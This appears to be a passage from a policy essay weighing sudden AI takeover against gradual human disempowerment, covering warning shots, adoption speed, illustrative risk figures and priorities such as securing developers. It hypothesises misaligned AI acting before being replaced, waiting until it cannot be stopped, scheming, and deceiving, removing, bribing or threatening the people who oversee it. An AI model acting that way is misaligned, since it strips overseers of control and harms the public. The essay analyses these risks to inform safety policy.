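Alexander expects a warning partly because current AI fails in bizarre and uncoordinated ways, and because its intelligence is improving faster than its worst behavior. At some stage an AI might be clever enough to run an important system and do something terrible with it, but not clever enough to wait until nobody could stop it. Even a rational AI that wanted to cause harm might act early. Most models can expect their developers to replace them before the point of no return, so it might prefer a small chance of success to none.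 He adds that many human terrorists attack with no chance of success.

On the other hand, most stories about warning shots require people to put still-erratic AI in charge of something dangerous. Alexander thinks people will probably hand over dangerous systems a small part at a time and fix errors as they go. AI might become superintelligent in a laboratory before then, and a superintelligent AI would probably know to wait. People might not treat smaller incidents as warnings. If a self-driving car crashes, its manufacturer and the press can call it a bug, whatever the AI was trying to do.

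If slow adoption leaves AI in control of few hospitals, weapons and power grids, AI will cause fewer accidents, but people will also have fewer chances to discover a problem while it is still small. During a long window, most warnings might have to come from AI companies' own tests and incidents. These can reach the public without a disaster. For example, warnings about rogue AI agents were widely reported before Quinnipiac's September poll. But nothing so far has produced a reaction like that of March 2020, when governments closed schools and businesses within weeks.

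### Losing influence before a takeover

Gradual disempowerment can finish only if no AI takes over first. If AI needed ten years to replace people throughout the economy and government, and the chance of a takeover were 3% a year, the chance of no takeover in those ten years would be about 74%.

The early stages of gradual disempowerment might also make a takeover easier. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a co-author says this is a large part of why the subject is interesting. The co-author compares gradual disempowerment to a race between AI developers, which raises the risk of takeover by pushing developers to cut corners, but admits that the paper doesn't develop the connection.

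A company that has to keep up with its rivals might let AI approve purchases, a ministry might let it draft regulations, and the people who used to check the results might forget how or take other jobs. Each change might be sensible, but a misaligned AI would end up with more passwords, more money and more officials who trusted it. Competition could also weaken the defenses. A critic in the same discussion suggests using AI "police" to catch other AI systems lying, and another reader replies that governments might cut funding for the police if they hindered economic growth.

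Duvenaud used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned. He thinks the most likely future is one where people gradually lose some of their influence, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

The critic on LessWrong thinks that power is more likely to end up with a small number of people, or with AI that is misaligned in a more straightforward way. The critic assumes that developers can stop AI from lying outrageously, that nobody gives AI strong property rights before trusting it, and that no major war breaks out. Shareholders would then still own the companies and collect the profits, and politicians could replace an AI system that was obviously doing harm. The critic is unsure about the first assumption and sees perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them.

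The author replies that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. An executive who notices that a company is causing harm can shut down a department, but that achieves little if every competitor is causing the same harm.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson largely agrees with the critic. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI is well aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Duvenaud is less sure that ownership protects people. He points to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new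 wealth.

Which side is right may not matter much for takeover risk. If a few hundred people controlled the most powerful AI, the army and most of the profits, a misaligned AI would only have to deceive or get rid of those people. The rest of the population would have little power to interfere. Concentrated human power could therefore be another stage on the way to a takeover.

### Slower or faster adoption

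Governments could try to slow firms' adoption of AI, which would preserve people's leverage but lengthen the window for a sudden takeover. They could also try to speed adoption up, but that would shorten the window by replacing people sooner.

The length of the window is a poor target for policy, though, because AI can still take over after it closes. Suppose takeover has just become possible, and the risk is 2% a year while people do most of the work. Once AI does most of it, the risk rises to 4% a year, because AI has more access and people have less power to resist. If slow adoption keeps the window open for ten years, the total risk over those years is about 18%. If fast adoption closes it after four, the risk during the window is about 8%, but the total risk over the same ten years is about 28%.

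These figures are made up, and the comparison would reverse if widespread AI made takeover harder. For example, well-aligned AI systems might guard against misaligned ones. Widespread use would also leave less idle computing power, which Carl Shulman compared to dry tinder. Faster adoption is safer only if such effects outweigh the extra access and the lost leverage, which probably depends on how well aligned most of the AI is.

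Several people who worry about gradual disempowerment favor measures that would slow adoption. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of key decisions and restricting AI's ownership of assets. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less worried about takeover, favor safety rules that would also slow adoption.

Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would last. He thinks it would be far harder to stop people from using AI than to stop companies from developing it, because every firm and country would gain by breaking the rules. Human overseers might not understand the decisions they review, and those who slowed things down by arguing could lose their jobs. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that AI will never take voters' jobs and then find no workable way to keep the promise. The 2026 votes against data centers show that voters can at least restrict the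 construction AI needs, which is easier to see and police than office workers' use of chatbots.

Supporters of faster adoption usually have reasons other than closing the window. According to Gage, Leading the Future, a campaign network with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, believes that AI means abundance and that regulation helps China and established companies. Davidson's argument is more about safety. He opposes stopping AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might make better decisions. That supports handing over work eventually, but it gives no reason to hurry while researchers still can't reliably tell whether a model is aligned.

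A misaligned AI would gain much more power from some jobs than from others, so a government could let AI spread freely through bookkeeping and translation while restricting its use in AI research, the armed forces and senior levels of government. These restrictions would give up little of the economic benefit, but they would apply to the organizations that most want an advantage over their rivals.

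Slowing AI development would shorten the window by delaying its start, without requiring anyone to hand over work sooner. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A slowdown would also give safety researchers more time, which changing the pace of adoption alone would not.

### Securing developers and protecting workers

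Davidson would prioritize AI takeover and AI-assisted coups over gradual disempowerment. By the time a takeover or coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful AI or group of people will be trying to make any response fail. Gradual disempowerment would happen more slowly and visibly. People would understand it better by then and have powerful AI to help them, and in the worst cases nearly everyone would want to stop it. For a government that accepts this argument, testing models, protecting them from theft and monitoring how AI companies use them are more urgent than saving jobs.

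Alexander's estimates are also a reason to focus on safety work inside AI companies. He puts the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity at 50% if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encouraged, and at 20% given what they actually do. These are personal guesses, but probably no program to protect jobs would reduce the risk by nearly as much.

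Gradual disempowerment makes voting, striking and protesting less effective, and these are the ways people would respond to it. This is a weakness in Davidson's advice to leave the problem until later. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, coordination and government in place before people lose their leverage. He thinks standard research on loss of control is still massively underfunded, and that research on keeping a whole civilization in line with human interests is even more underfunded, though it is much harder to make progress on.

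Whether securing AI developers or protecting people's political leverage should come first depends partly on the window. In a long window, takeover would become possible years before most people lose their jobs, so securing developers should come first. If displacement comes first, people could lose their political leverage while AI is still too weak to take over, so protecting that leverage would be more urgent.

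Some ways of protecting workers would do little for safety. A tax on AI profits could give displaced people a good income but would leave them with no labor to withhold. Keeping people in essential jobs at power stations, data centers and chip factories would preserve leverage over AI, even if most office workers lost their jobs. These essential workers would have to be numerous and spread across enough employers that an AI couldn't easily bribe or threaten them all. They would also need to find out if a model had turned against its developers. For that they would depend on whistleblowers and on outside inspectors with access to AI companies and the freedom to publish what they found.
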